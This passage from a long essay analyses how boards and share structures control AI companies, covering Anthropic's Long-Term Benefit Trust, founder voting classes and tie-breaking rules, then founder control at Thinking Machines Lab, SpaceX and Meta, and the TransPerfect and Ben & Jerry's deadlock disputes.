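Anthropic did not name the four directors it counted in April, and outsiders have disagreed about one of them. In loops' account, the trust's seats belonged to Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and Kreps, whose seat was still vacant in October. Common shareholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi.

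Kingston noted that Anthropic's announcement about Liddell did not mention the trust, although its announcements about Kreps and Hastings had. After an exchange with Stein-Perlman, he thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei. On this theory, the trust gained control of her seat in November 2024 and left her in it.

The account by loops is more convincing because it rests on a later certificate. It also fits Anthropic's wording better, since a co-founder who stayed in her seat is an odd example of a director the trust had "appointed". Both accounts give the trust four seats in April and three directors after Kreps left. But if Daniela Amodei held one of the four seats, the trust had picked only three of the seven directors, and it would have had to replace a founder to be sure of a majority independent of management.

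Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus of 26 October, says that the Class T directors will be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. That phrase includes vacant seats, so the trust can be entitled to fill a majority of the seats while the directors it has chosen hold only half the votes.

Anthropic also says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. The trust has four of the seven seats, so a restriction on any one of them would leave it sure of only three, short of a majority.

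### The chief executive's extra vote

When Kreps left, Anthropic had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive broke ties, according to loops, whereas a tied motion would have failed on OpenAI's evenly split board in 2023.

Under the March 2025 version of Anthropic's certificate, if the board tied on a matter while the chief executive was a director, he got an additional vote on it unless he had a conflict of interest or some other personal interest in the matter. He could therefore break a tie over the budget, but presumably not one over his own dismissal.

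The next table shows how a vacancy in one of the trust's seats could affect a vote under those rules, assuming the trust's directors vote together against the other three.

| Motion | Seven directors | Six directors, one trust seat vacant |
|---|---|---|
| The trust's directors move to delay a model | Passes, 4–3 | Fails, the chief executive breaks the tie |
| The other directors move to release a model | Fails, 3–4 | Passes, the chief executive breaks the tie |
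| The trust's directors move to dismiss the chief executive | Passes, 4–3 | Fails, 3–3 with no extra vote |

On an even-numbered board, a tied vote normally preserves the status quo. Under this rule, a tie favours the chief executive, who can use his extra vote to pass new motions as well as block them. Where the extra vote does not apply, a tied vote on removing him leaves him in his job.

The rule is practical, since a company that spends billions of dollars on computing cannot leave its budget undecided for months. It also gives the chief executive less reason to worry about a vacancy among the directors who supervise him. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's directors have split along these lines, and the trust does not choose its directors to oppose management. Hastings or Liddell may agree with Amodei about most things.

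The trust can fill its own seats at any time without the board's consent, so, unlike at OpenAI in 2023, a split on the board cannot keep one of them empty. Even so, Kreps's seat was vacant from 22 May until at least 7 October, almost twenty weeks. This was slightly longer than OpenAI's six-member board left its three seats empty before dismissing Altman. In the announcements described here, neither Anthropic nor the trust explained the delay.

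#### A rule that had weakened the trust's majority

Until 2026, a voting rule was another obstacle for the trust's directors. Under the March 2025 certificate, certain decisions could require the support of either the director elected by investors or at least 61 percent of the directors in office. A confidential agreement with investors listed those decisions.

The threshold was slightly higher than the majority that Anthropic had promised the trust. With three of five directors, the trust's appointees would have held 60 percent of the votes and needed a fourth. On a full board of seven, its four appointees would have held 57 percent and needed a fifth. If dismissing the chief executive was on the confidential list, the trust's directors could not have done it alone, even with every seat filled.

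loops reports that Anthropic had removed this rule from its certificate by October 2026. The certificate still gave the investors' director one special power: investors would get protection against dilution from certain issues of new stock unless she approved them. loops thinks the confidential agreement probably gave her other powers. The change made a simple majority more useful to the trust, although the trust no longer had one among the sitting directors. These rules applied before the listing, and loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again before it sold shares to the public.

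### The founders' share

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). A listing normally dilutes founders' votes, and Anthropic's founders already had few. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei owned only about 2 percent of the company, one of the smallest stakes in decades for a founder and chief executive taking a company public.

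Anthropic solved this for the founders with a single share of a new class. Its prospectus describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors |
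| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters |

The Class F share carries no right to profits. When Anthropic issues more shares, the number of votes attached to the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1 percent, according to the account of the final prospectus in Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Anthropic warns investors that this could make an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

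General matters include the election of every director outside Class T. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock had their own seat, held by Razavi. Now shareholders as a whole elect the directors whom the trust does not, and the founders have more than half of the votes. Investors have therefore lost the one seat they could fill without the founders' agreement. If the founders vote together, they and the trust choose the whole board.

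UA.News, citing CNBC, reports that Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its directors. Such companies are exempt from Nasdaq's usual requirement that a majority of directors be independent. This leaves the board's independence to the trust, which could create an independent majority by filling all four of its seats with outsiders.

#### What happens when the founders disagree

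Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, regardless of shareholding, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A majority directs how the LLC votes its Class F share, although some decisions need more than a majority. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can therefore control a general vote. Each founder personally holds between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, so if Amodei's stake is about 2 percent, four founders who together own roughly 8 percent of Anthropic can outvote everyone else.

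*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, presents this as spreading power among a close group instead of concentrating it in the chief executive. Amodei has one of the seven votes and needs three colleagues to agree with him. But his colleagues work for him or alongside him, and they have stayed together since leaving OpenAI in 2020, so they may vote as a bloc as long as the company is doing well.

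There are seven founders, an odd number, but nothing fixes the number at seven. If one left, the other six could split three to three. The next table assumes that every remaining founder votes and that the decision needs only a simple majority.

| Founders left | Votes needed to direct the share | Can they split evenly? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes |
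| 3 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 2 | Yes |

Founder LLC deals with a split differently from the board. Libnanews reports that if no majority agrees, it generally divides the Class F votes in the same proportions as the votes of Class A shareholders, provided that enough of those shareholders take part. For example, if six founders split three to three over a candidate for director and 70 percent of Class A votes favour the candidate, 70 percent of the Class F votes also go to the candidate, who wins with 70 percent overall.

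A tie among the founders thus leaves the decision to the other shareholders. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, but their holdings are nearly equal, so the votes of three founders on each side would almost cancel out. This gives any three founders some bargaining power, since they can let outside investors decide if they dislike the other three's choice. It also gives all six a reason to settle their differences privately if they want to keep control.

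If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Two remaining founders could therefore keep the share for about eighteen months. Libnanews mentions other triggers for ending the share, including the dissolution of Founder LLC. Once the share is gone, Class A shareholders would elect the directors outside Class T, and the trust would keep its own seats if its stock was still in place.

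### Too few trustees

The trust has also had vacancies. Two of its first five trustees left within months. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in April 2024. In August 2024, Stein-Perlman complained that the trust had replaced neither. By Kingston's count, the trust again had three trustees in mid-2026, but only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was an original member. The others were Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

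If the trust decides by simple majority, two of three trustees could choose most of the board of a company that investors had valued at $965 billion. Adding a fourth trustee would spread that power more widely, but the trust could then split two to two. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a divided trust could struggle to agree on a fifth member to break the tie, as could a nonprofit board that appoints its own members.

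A tie among trustees could also give Amodei, the chief executive, the deciding vote when the company's board is tied. If two trustees wanted one independent candidate for an empty seat and two wanted another, the seat would stay empty. The board would then have six directors, and under the rules that loops describes, Amodei would break its ties.

How likely that is depends on the trust agreement, which governs the trustees' own votes and was not public when loops wrote in October 2026. The agreement could prevent the problem by giving the chair a casting vote or setting a deadline for filling seats.

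The trustees' expertise has also changed. Stein-Perlman considered Christiano and Matheny experts on AI safety. Kingston judged that the 2026 trustees could represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but were weaker on the risk of people losing control of AI systems. The blog thezvi similarly concluded that the trust looked like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

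The trust chose Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, who have all run or helped to run very large organisations. None of them built a career in AI safety. Anthropic's argument for Narasimhan was that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant to deciding when a powerful product is safe enough to release. But the directors who know most about the technology are the company's own executives, so the trust's directors may have to rely on the people they supervise on technical questions.

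### Whether anyone can end the trust

Anthropic said from the start that stockholders could change the trust without its trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed. It called these provisions a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, and said the required supermajorities would rise as the trust gained power. Fortune (2026) refers to a "kill switch". Fried and Reiter defend giving investors such an override, drawing on the dispute at the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's.

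Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the power to abolish the trust could make it useless even if no one used that power. The trust exists to resist people with a great deal of money at stake. If those people can abolish it, trustees who want to keep their powers may avoid provoking them. Outsiders would then see no conflict between the trust and investors, and they could not tell whether the two sides agreed or the trustees were afraid.

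He also put weight on Anthropic's secrecy. The company had published neither the trust agreement nor the percentages, and he saw little harm in publishing them unless they looked bad. This argument is weaker than the first, because companies often keep agreements with investors private, and an unfavourable percentage is only one possible reason.

#### How high the bar was before the listing

Stein-Perlman later obtained the certificate and found it slightly reassuring. An amendment that weakened the trust needed a supermajority of stockholders and at least 75 percent of the board. That meant four directors on a board of five, and would mean five on a board of six or six on a board of seven. Any two directors could therefore block an amendment, so the trust's appointees could protect the trust before they were a majority.

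The March 2025 certificate set the stockholders' threshold at 85 percent of the voting stock. Alternatively, stockholders could win three separate votes: 75 percent of the founders' shares, half of the first series of preferred stock, and 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock. Google and Amazon could not help reach either threshold because their shares carried no votes. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, had made the same point in 2024 in reply to concerns about the two companies' influence.

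Based on these numbers, investors probably could not easily have ended the trust against the founders' wishes. If the seven founders held equal numbers of founders' shares, any two who objected would have kept the vote below 75 percent. The seven together owned about 14 percent of the company, and a larger share of the voting stock, so they could probably have stopped the other route too. The trust was less safe if founders and investors both wanted it gone, which is when an independent check would matter most.

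The certificate was also only one of the two documents that mattered, and the other, the trust agreement, was unpublished. Stein-Perlman noticed that the certificate, read literally, let the trust's stock exist for ever unless the trust agreed to convert it, which did not fit Anthropic's description of a failsafe. Two years later, loops found no provision in the newer certificate that allowed shareholders to override the trust. Both concluded that any power to override the trust was probably in the trust agreement.

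One clause of that agreement was public, and it lets stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough "enforce" the trust. Stein-Perlman first worried this was a way to control the trustees. Someone independent of Anthropic then told him the clause was a normal feature of Delaware law and applied only if the trust broke its own rules. He welcomed this but had not verified it.

#### What changed with the listing

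The listing shifted the power to override the trust towards Anthropic's founders and employees. According to thezvi, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. These shares expire when the Class F share does.

This answers part of Stein-Perlman's objection. A fund that buys Class A stock and wants faster growth has no obvious way to abolish the trust unless the founders agree. The employees with the most votes have also promised to give away the most money, so a fall in the share price would cost them less personally.

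The trust's job includes supervising the founders, two of whom run the company. If it replaced directors to dismiss Amodei, he and his co-founders could ask the staff to help them remove its powers. OpenAI's staff helped to reverse Altman's dismissal, though they had no formal vote. Anthropic's employees may care more about the trust's purpose, and those who joined for the company's safety mission might side with the trustees. But they would have to choose, probably quickly, between trustees most of them had never met and executives they worked for.

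It is unclear from the public record how strong the trust is. Its power to appoint directors is real, since it has used it, and its appointees became a majority of the board before the 2027 deadline. But none of those appointments is known to have gone against the wishes of the founders or investors, and Daniela Amodei publicly welcomed both Liddell and Narasimhan. There is also no public record of the trust removing a director. Its power would be better tested if the trustees wanted a director whom the founders opposed.

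## Thinking Machines Lab, SpaceX and Meta: boards where one person cannot be outvoted

At Thinking Machines Lab, SpaceX and Meta, one person can settle a dispute alone, whereas Anthropic's seven founders need a majority among themselves to use their joint 50.1 percent of the votes. Mira Murati reportedly negotiated a vote on Thinking Machines Lab's board that outweighs all the others combined. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, through their shares. These boards are unlikely to stay deadlocked against them for long, but also have little power to stop what they are determined to do.

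### Murati's vote on the board

Murati, who briefly replaced Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, runs Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up founded in February 2025. That spring she was negotiating a $2 billion investment led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the deal would give Murati one more vote on the board than all the other directors combined.

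On a board of five, Murati would have five votes and the other directors would have four between them, so she would win even if they all opposed her. The total number of votes would be odd whatever the size of the board, so the directors could not tie if they all voted.

| Directors | Murati's votes | Other directors' votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
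| 7 | 7 | 6 | 13 |

This right is much stronger than a casting vote, which only breaks ties. Garfinkle notes that Murati might be able to abstain. If she did, or withdrew because of a conflict of interest, the other four could still split two to two.

The other directors might not be able to stop Murati by staying away from meetings, either. When a company's certificate gives directors unequal votes, the Delaware Code counts majorities in votes instead of people. If Thinking Machines is a Delaware corporation, her five votes out of nine could make a quorum by themselves.

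The Information also reported that each of the founding team's shares would have 100 times the votes of a standard share. Founders who together owned 1 percent of the company would have slightly more than half of the shareholder votes, so investors would struggle to vote Murati off the board. But these votes belong to the whole founding team, and several of its members have since left.

It is unclear whether Murati still has the board vote, or whether the final deal included it. Thinking Machines declined to comment to Garfinkle. *Thinking Machines Lab*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki copied from a March 2026 Wikipedia article, still describes the vote in the present tense, but that is weak evidence.

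New investors could also demand its removal. Garfinkle explains that later funding rounds tend to bring back conventional terms if a company performs poorly. In September 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported talks on a round of $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half coming from the chipmaker Nvidia. Thinking Machines also plans to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's hardware, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*. Supplying both money and chips would put Nvidia in a strong position to bargain over the board.

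### Musk's shares in SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026 and listed on the stock market in June. Musk is its chief executive, chief technical officer and chair. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that each Class A share, the kind sold to the public, has one vote, and each Class B share has ten. It also states that Musk would hold 82.3 percent of the votes after the listing if the banks managing the sale bought all the extra shares available to them, which SpaceX (2026) announced they did.

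Musk has these votes with about 46 percent of the shares. About a fifth of the company's votes come from shares that he can already vote but has not fully earned. To earn one award of a billion shares, he must stay at SpaceX while it reaches a series of market-value targets and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. He would have a majority of the votes even without the unearned shares.

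Class B holders also elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up. That gave them five of the eight seats at the listing. A few days later, SpaceX added Roelof Botha, a venture capitalist, as a ninth director, and the Class B holders still had five seats. Musk owns 91.6 percent of the Class B shares, so he chooses those five directors, and his overall majority lets him choose the other four. He can remove any of them without giving a reason.

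Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, as chair or as chief executive. Wang and Binnie, reporting for Reuters, concluded that no one can dismiss him without his consent. SpaceX's board lacks even the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. Boards at companies with two classes of shares usually keep that power, even if the founder can block them in practice, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

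Class B holders keep their 51 percent of the seats as long as a single Class B share exists. Most sales convert Class B shares into Class A, so the number of Class B shares should fall over time. SpaceX warns that if Musk gave up enough of his Class B shares, another holder could acquire a majority of the rest and take control of the board, possibly with a small stake in the company.

When SpaceX listed, its board judged five of its eight directors to be independent under Nasdaq's rules. Of the five, Ira Ehrenpreis also sits on the board of Musk's car company, Tesla, and Steve Jurvetson used to. Two more, Donald Harrison and Luke Nosek, hold Class B seats. The board therefore had a majority that counted as independent, but all five depended on Musk's votes to keep their seats.

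### Zuckerberg's shares in Meta

PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal, puts Zuckerberg's share of the votes at more than 61 percent. This is consistent with the company's own figures. The Class B shares that Meta (2026) counted at its annual meeting in May carried about 61 percent of all the votes, although some of those shares may belong to other holders.

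Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* lists twelve candidates for the board, eleven of them independent. A board of twelve can tie six to six. Seven directors could outvote Zuckerberg and, unless Meta's own rules prevent it, dismiss him as chief executive. But he holds a majority of the shareholder votes, which would normally let him replace those seven, and the new board could reinstate him.

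Other shareholders have even less power to overrule him. Supporters of a human rights proposal calculate that it won more than 46 percent of the votes cast in 2025 by shareholders other than Zuckerberg (ICCR, *Meta SEC Filing*, 2026). If he controls 61 percent of the votes and everyone votes, that is about 18 percent of the total. Even a proposal that every other shareholder supported would fail, with 39 percent. Meta's shareholders rejected more outside proposals in May 2026, according to Barchart (2026).

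The table compares the three founders' positions, assuming that Murati has the vote described in 2025 and that each director at SpaceX and Meta has one vote.

| | Murati | Musk | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the other directors outvote the founder at a meeting? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who can dismiss the founder as chief executive? | The board, but only if she agrees | Class B holders, so in effect Musk | Normally the board |
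| Who can remove directors? | Normally shareholders, with extra votes for the founding team | Musk | Normally Zuckerberg |

### How a controller prevents deadlock

A tie becomes a deadlock only if nobody can end it. If SpaceX's eight directors had split four to four over one of Musk's plans, he could have replaced a director who opposed him and won the next vote. Murati could end a tie on Thinking Machines Lab's board without replacing anyone.

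A controller can also fill empty seats quickly. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026) reports that Botha joined less than a week after the listing, whereas three seats on OpenAI's board stayed empty for months.

This works only while the controller is able and willing to decide. A founder who puts off a decision can delay a company as much as a divided board can, and the directors cannot force a decision. Illness or death could leave nobody in charge. SpaceX tells investors that it depends heavily on Musk, who also runs Tesla, and that finding a successor could be slow.

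Ending deadlock this way also loses the benefit of several people's judgement. In the earlier voting model, a board of five was right 83.7 percent of the time by majority vote. If one director can outvote the other four, that falls to 70 percent, the accuracy of a single director, and the board passes 30 percent of bad motions instead of 16.3 percent. The other directors can still offer advice, but the controller can ignore it.

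Suppose Murati wants to release a model and her four fellow directors think it is too dangerous. Her five votes would outnumber their four. She could also dismiss an executive who had warned them about the model. Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, but Murati's vote would decide how much weight the board gave to the interests of people affected by its products.

A majority of SpaceX's directors could vote to delay a new version of Grok, but they could not dismiss Musk if he ignored the vote. He could also replace enough of them to reverse the decision, though a public fight over their removal might embarrass him.

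SpaceX planned only two board committees at its listing, one for audit and one for pay and nominations. Neither has a role like that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. SpaceX's board could create a safety committee, and Nosek would bring some relevant experience, since he was a director of the AI company DeepMind before Google bought it. But Musk could remove the committee's members from the board.

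SpaceX has already had problems with Grok. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company acknowledges past investigations and lawsuits over claims about harmful or inaccurate AI output, and warns that it may not find every fault in its AI before harm occurs.

### Why investors accept it

Greg Sands, a venture capitalist, told Garfinkle that Murati's vote solves a common problem for founders. Investors often get a board seat when they put in money, so after several funding rounds they can outnumber everyone else. For example, if a board of five had two investors and two more joined, investors would hold four of the seven seats. Under the reported formula, Murati's vote would rise from five to seven and the other directors' combined votes from four to six, so she would keep control.

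This is a good reason to protect a founder from an investor majority, but Murati's vote also overrides directors who have no ties to investors. Limiting investors' seats would address the same problem and leave independent directors with some power.

Don Butler, another investor, gave a financial reason for giving up control. Investors got a chance to own part of the next Google or Meta, and if the start-up failed, they could assume that a large technology company would pay at least $1 billion or $2 billion to hire Murati's team, which would return their money. Justin Stevens, who runs the investment firm Overlap Holdings, argued that such terms can simply put in writing that the founder is already in charge.

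The investment site Webull summarises supporters' broader case for Musk's control as speed and a long-term focus. A controller can approve a huge data centre without months of bargaining, and can delay a profitable model without fear that investors will object. This is the best argument for giving control to a founder who takes safety seriously, but control offers no protection if the founder is careless or wrong.

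Nnamdi Okike, also a venture capitalist, objected that a founder who wins every vote "invalidates the core function of the board", which is to govern major decisions such as a sale of the company. He expected few investors to agree to such terms, although Sands had seen similar ones in another deal the same month.

In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter on behalf of pension funds and other large investors, the Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX for one vote per share. Failing that, it asked for the extra votes to end within a limited period, for which it generally recommends seven years. It also called for a substantially independent board and either an independent chair or a lead independent director with real powers.

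According to Epstein's *Public Company, Private Control*, Mark Uyeda, a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has answered that investors who dislike SpaceX's governance need not buy its shares. That is less helpful to funds that must hold whatever is in a stock index, and it does not help people who own no shares but could be harmed by the company's AI.

### Pressure from outside the boardroom

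The filings and news reports described here include no case in which directors of Thinking Machines, SpaceX or Meta restrained the controller on AI safety. Directors may have done so privately, but there is no public evidence for these companies comparable to Zico Kolter's testimony about delays at OpenAI.

Staff can put pressure on a controller by leaving. In January 2026 Murati announced at a company meeting that she had dismissed a co-founder, Barret Zoph. Two researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, resigned over Slack before the meeting ended, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. All three were returning to OpenAI (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026), published on a Russian business site, reports that about a third of the staff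 had left by November.

Murati could win any vote about Zoph's job, but she could not stop his colleagues from leaving, and their departure put a planned funding round at a $50 billion valuation in doubt. The risk of such departures gives a founder a reason to listen to staff. However, this dispute was about Zoph's performance and contact with competitors, and there is no sign that safety played a part.

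Lawsuits and regulators can also force a controller to change course, though often only after the harm is done. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise the issue at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times.

SpaceX's shareholders have fewer ways to apply such pressure. In *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026), the law professor Ann Lipton argues that Musk is removing the three strongest powers shareholders have over a chief executive, starting with their votes. Under SpaceX's bylaws, shareholders must together own at least 3 percent of the company, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, to sue the directors on its behalf. The bylaws also bar class actions and jury trials.

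To put most proposals to a vote, shareholders need the same 3 percent and must seek support from holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18 percent, so anyone making a proposal would have to seek his support.

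## TransPerfect and Ben and Jerry's: two companies whose governance got stuck

At SpaceX or Meta, a founder who controls the votes can end a split on the board. At TransPerfect, a translation company, the only directors were two founders with equal power, so neither could end a split. A Delaware court took almost four years to separate them. Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, had an odd number of board seats and a large, settled majority, but it got stuck because its board and its owner both claimed authority over the same decision. Two law scholars use that dispute as a warning about OpenAI and Anthropic.

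### TransPerfect's two directors

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded TransPerfect in 1992 while living together in a dormitory at New York University's business school. They became engaged in 1996, and Elting broke off the engagement a year later. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Shawe v. Elting* (2017), the two ran the company as co-chief executives, and it grew to more than 3,500 full-time employees. From 2007 they were also its only directors.

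TransPerfect's bylaws provided for three directors unless the shareholders fixed a different number, so the board may have had two directors only because nobody filled the third seat. Filling it would have taken both founders' agreement, because if they disagreed on a candidate, both a board vote and a shareholder vote would have tied. Elting held 50 of the 100 shares, Shawe held 49, and his mother, Shirley Shawe, held one, which let the company count as majority-owned by women. The trial judge, Andre Bouchard, found that Shawe treated his mother's share as his own.

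Each founder could therefore veto whatever the other wanted. They held up each other's plans for acquisitions, payments to shareholders, hiring, bonuses and office locations, which Bouchard called "mutual hostaging". Elting refused to pay the lawyers who were defending the company in a patent case. Shawe refused to sign leases and interfered with the payroll and the annual audit. Acquisitions had generally brought in 16.5 to 20 percent of the company's yearly revenue, but the company made none after 2013.

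Much of the damage came from Shawe's conduct outside the boardroom. He intercepted Elting's mail, read her emails to her lawyers and secretly hired staff using fabricated documents. In December 2014, with lawsuits already under way, he arranged to sit near her on a night flight to Paris and claimed to have had "no idea" that she would be on it. A third director could have broken the ties over leases and acquisitions, but would have had no vote on most of this conduct.

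### The legal tests and the forced sale

The founders filed four lawsuits against each other in May 2014. In one of them, Elting asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian under section 226 of the Delaware Code and to have the custodian sell the company. The section gives a shareholder of a divided company two main routes:

- **Shareholder deadlock.** At a meeting held to elect directors, the shareholders are so divided that they fail to elect successors to directors whose terms have expired. The applicant does not have to show any harm to the business.
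- **Director deadlock.** The board is too divided to act, the shareholders cannot end the division, and the business is suffering irreparable injury or faces it.

Even then, the court can decline to act. Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver* describes a December 2022 case in which the court found that the applicant had not met the test.

Elting and Shawe agreed that they could not elect directors, which was enough for the first route. They disputed the second because TransPerfect was profitable. Shawe said the law required "imminent corporate paralysis". The Delaware Supreme Court saw no real difference between that standard and irreparable injury, which can include damage to a company's reputation, customer relationships and staff morale. TransPerfect's chief operating officer had written of a "mass exodus" from the accounting and finance departments, and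 major clients had raised concerns about the feud.

Bouchard tried milder measures before ordering a sale. After a six-day trial, he appointed a custodian whose only role was to mediate, and when almost three months of talks failed, he gave the founders another month. In August 2015 he considered three remedies. Leaving the founders alone would have let the harm continue. Making the custodian a third director would have broken the ties, but because the founders were "relatively young", the court might have had to supervise the company for decades. He chose the third remedy, a sale, which he called a last resort.

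Shawe appealed, arguing that a court could not order the sale of a solvent company against a shareholder's wishes. In February 2017 four of the five justices upheld the order. They said he had raised the argument too late and it was wrong in any case, because section 226 requires a custodian to keep the business running "except when the Court shall otherwise order". Justice Valihura dissented. She pointed out that shares are personal property, and that other Delaware statutes are explicit when they allow someone to take a shareholder's shares. Nobody involved could name an earlier case in which a court had used section 226 to sell a company over a shareholder's objection.

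The fight continued after the ruling on appeal. The Delaware Court of Chancery later described Shawe's "aggressive campaign of collateral litigation" against Elting, her husband, her advisers and the custodian. The court refused his mother's request to order a new shareholder election, according to LexBlog's *Chancery Denies Application for Interlocutory Appeal in TransPerfect Global, Inc. Case* (2017). Shawe then won the auction he had opposed, at a price of $770 million according to an article on TransPerfect's website. Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018) reports that the Supreme Court affirmed the sale on 3 May 2018.

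TransPerfect could not make acquisitions or elect a board because its two founders were evenly split. Their hostility explains most of the company's other problems, and their equal shareholdings made both the split and the hostility permanent. If Elting had held 51 shares, she could have elected a third director and quickly ended the deadlock, although Shawe would probably have sued. The court's remedy did not depend on who was more to blame, and it left the company with Shawe, the founder whose conduct the judges had criticised most.

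### Whether OpenAI's 2023 stall could have met the tests

Section 226 also covers charities. Anyone who applies for a custodian at a charitable corporation without shares must send a copy of the application to Delaware's attorney general within a week (FindLaw, *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226*). The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit were also its members, according to the certificate of incorporation cited in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). If members can apply where there are no shareholders, as the rule for charities implies, any one of OpenAI's six directors could have asked for a custodian in the autumn of 2023.

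| What section 226 asks | TransPerfect | OpenAI, July to November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the directors reach the vote they need? | No | Probably not on new directors, but they could on other matters |
| Can shareholders or members end the division? | No | No, because the directors were the only members |
| Is the business suffering or facing irreparable injury? | Yes | No clear sign before 17 November |
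| Has an election of directors failed? | Yes, both founders agreed that it had | None is known |

OpenAI would probably have failed the director test, because its deadlock and its injury came at different times. The board seems to have been deadlocked over the three empty seats while the business was thriving. When the business was close to collapse in November, three of the four remaining directors still agreed, so the board could reach a vote. Section 226 offers no remedy when a majority has made a ruinous decision. OpenAI would have come closest to meeting the test if Ilya Sutskever, the fourth director, had denied the others a quorum.

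The election route would have been easier because it requires no injury. If the nonprofit had held an election of directors and its six members had split three to three, any of them could have gone to court. FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election of Quorum* describes a similar case at a family company. Its shareholders deadlocked over electing directors in 1998, so the nine sitting directors stayed on. The five outsiders left during 1999, leaving four siblings on the board. When two of the siblings refused to attend that year's shareholder meeting, the other two applied for a custodian.

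Bouchard's objection to a tie-breaking director would also have been weaker at OpenAI. TransPerfect's founders needed someone to settle disagreements about almost everything, possibly for decades, while OpenAI's directors needed help filling three seats, after which the custodian could have left.

But none of them had much reason to apply. A lawsuit over the board's membership would have alerted Sam Altman to his opponents' plans, and it would have been slow. Elting waited almost fifteen months for a ruling on her petition, whereas OpenAI's board had six members for only about eighteen weeks.

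### Ben & Jerry's: a board against its owner

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To secure the deal, it agreed that Ben & Jerry's would keep an eleven-seat board, with nine seats for independent directors who chose their own successors. Only a majority of those nine could ask for one of them to be removed. Unilever filled the other two seats, so a tie between the two sides was unlikely.

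The agreement divided authority by subject. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the "essential integrity" of its brand, and it controlled charitable giving. It could block the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that a majority reasonably found inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive, ran finance and operations, and had every power not given to the board.

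The arrangement worked for two decades, at least in public. The board says that in 2008 it stopped the chief executive Unilever had chosen from closing a plant in Vermont. But according to Fried and Reiter, the directors considered suing Unilever more than once during those years.

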